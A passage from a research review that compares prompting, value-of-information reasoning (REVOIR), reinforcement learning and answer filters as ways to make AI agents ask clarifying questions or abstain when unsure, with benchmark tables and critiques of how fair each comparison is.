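| GLM-4.7 | 5% → 61% | 65% → 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30% → 74% | 24% → 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% → 73% | 27% → 28% |

The new prompt helped most when a model had rarely asked questions before. DeepSeek already asked about nearly every incomplete task, and the published rates imply that the new prompt mainly made it ask about more of the complete ones (66%, up from 39%). The rates also imply that some of the 100 planned runs are missing, so the drop in finished tasks may partly reflect a different mix of tasks.

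Averaged over the five models, the F1 score for asking on the right tasks rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping. But half the tasks were missing details, so an agent that asked every time would score 0.67. On shopping, GPT-OSS-120B asked questions on roughly a quarter of the incomplete requests and 84% of the complete ones, so something other than missing details must have prompted most of its questions.

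The two numbers may not account for all of the gains. The new prompt also instructs the agent to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, while the comparison prompt only instructs it to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. A prompt with the stronger wording and no numbers might have done as well.

The method needs no extra calls to the model, but it gives the model more to reason about. Average success across all five of Matsnev's tests was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% with the single score. That difference could be chance, but GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32% to 19% on website tasks with nothing removed. Matsnev found that in failed runs, agents often spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

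Matsnev argues that developers should train this skill into models instead of prompting for it, but tested no trained model. The paper cites SAGE-Agent, a system in which GRPO training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. Those results come from other tasks and a much smaller model, so they don't show that training would beat the prompt.

### Calculating whether a question is worth asking

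REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses simulation to estimate whether a question is worth the user's effort. For a factual query, a language model lists up to five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates the user's reply to each question under each meaning, and estimates how good its answer would be after each reply.

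The calculation also covers users who can correct a wrong answer. In one query, the user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Suppose the model is 70% sure that the user means the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, and gives the other 30% to the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1.

| | Answer "Gwenn" at once | Ask first |
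|---|---|---|
| The first answer is final | 0.7 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| The user can correct it | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 | 0.9 |

If the user can correct the answer, asking first is worse because it carries a penalty of 0.1 every time, while a correction is needed in only 30% of cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR at its most economical setting asked 1.9 questions per query when its answer was final and 1.0 when users could correct it. When simply prompted to reason and then ask or answer, the same model asked 3.8 questions when its answer was final and 4.5 when users could correct it.

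REVOIR's final answers were no better, though. They scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.541 for the ordinary prompt. REVOIR asked half as many questions but used about four times as many tokens (10,600 per query, compared with 2,600), which may be a good trade if the user's time is valuable.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions. It scored about 0.45, below the 0.495 it got by answering immediately. They suggest that the training set was too small and that training rewarded questions for making a short reference answer more probable, which may not lead to better full answers. The result shows that fine-tuning can fail, but it doesn't show how REVOIR compares with successful training.

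A second test has a stronger trained competitor. An agent prepares breakfast for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and its score is the share of those preferences that it satisfies. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B for people who did not appear in the training data:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 36.8% | 2.4 |
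| Trained with STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Trained with Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO trains a model to ask the questions that would have helped it act like a fully informed agent. REVOIR beat it by 13 points with about a fifth as many questions, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers copied the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, and REVOIR asked all its questions before starting work, while the other agents could ask along the way. The researchers consider this difference in timing a handicap for REVOIR, but it still makes the task different.

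REVOIR's advantage also depends on how it represents preferences, not just on its rule for when to ask. Its best version lists possible preferences covering the whole breakfast and estimates the probability of each one separately. A version that weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences without examples, no better than the ordinary prompt, and 48% to 50% with them. The ordinary prompt included neither the list nor the examples, so some of the gain may come from better information about breakfasts.

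### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can leave a model unchanged and hide the answers that are probably wrong, instead of training it to abstain. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using factual questions. They scored responses with a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the required confidence.

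The comparison included four versions of reinforcement learning, each trained three times, and two filters that judge the same answers. The simple filter asks the original model whether its own answer is true, then converts the response into a probability using two numbers fitted to 500 practice answers. The learned filter is a small add-on to the model, trained on 8,000 examples of the model's right and wrong answers.

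The table gives average results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. "Best trained version" is the one of the four kinds of reinforcement learning that did best on TriviaQA, the set the training questions came from. NQ-Open is a different set of questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
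| Best trained version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstains | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The prompt did worst by far, so reinforcement learning taught the model something that an instruction couldn't. But on TriviaQA the simple filter, which leaves the model unchanged, scored higher than all four trained versions. Terven and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the trained versions varied a lot between runs. At the higher threshold, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000.

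The learned filter is the more convincing success. It answered more questions than the simple filter, with fewer errors, and scored higher in all three training runs. Each run took under 40 minutes, compared with about two hours for reinforcement learning, though the filter has to check every answer once the system is in use. Because the filter is itself trained, its success supports training a filter to judge answers rather than avoiding training.

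On NQ-Open, every method did worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. The filters' probabilities came from TriviaQA and didn't carry over well enough to NQ-Open. Scores were also low partly because automatic grading rejected valid answers whose wording didn't match the reference. After a partial human review, the learned filter's score was still slightly below zero.

This kind of filter can hide a bad answer, but it can't determine what the user meant. If an agent can delete files, the check would also need to run before the agent acts, since hiding its report afterwards wouldn't restore them.

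### What training adds

CollabLLM probably has the fairest test of training against a prompt, because both versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The trained version did slightly better on the tasks and saved people more time. In CIGAsk's example, the trained model also asked a more precise question than the prompted one. Training seems to improve what small models ask and how they use the reply, which an instruction to ask more doesn't do reliably.

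The case for training is weaker for the strongest models. In Pu and colleagues' tests, adding a note about the user doubled the number of questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, and a developer can change such a note quickly. Even a model trained to follow a stated penalty for asking questions, like Berant and colleagues', must still be told what the penalty is.

Whether training costs less depends on how often people use the agent. A developer pays for training once, while REVOIR's extra 8,000 tokens per query would add up to 8 billion tokens over a million queries. An outside rule is easier to change and works on models that the developer can't train. These advantages may matter more for a small product.

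None of these comparisons tests the approaches on equal terms. Terven and colleagues trained the learned filter on 2,000 questions but used 504 for each reinforcement-learning run. REVOIR had access to preference profiles that the ordinary prompt lacked, and Matsnev compared prompts only with other prompts. None of the three papers shows whether a rule such as REVOIR's would still help a model that had already learned to ask well.
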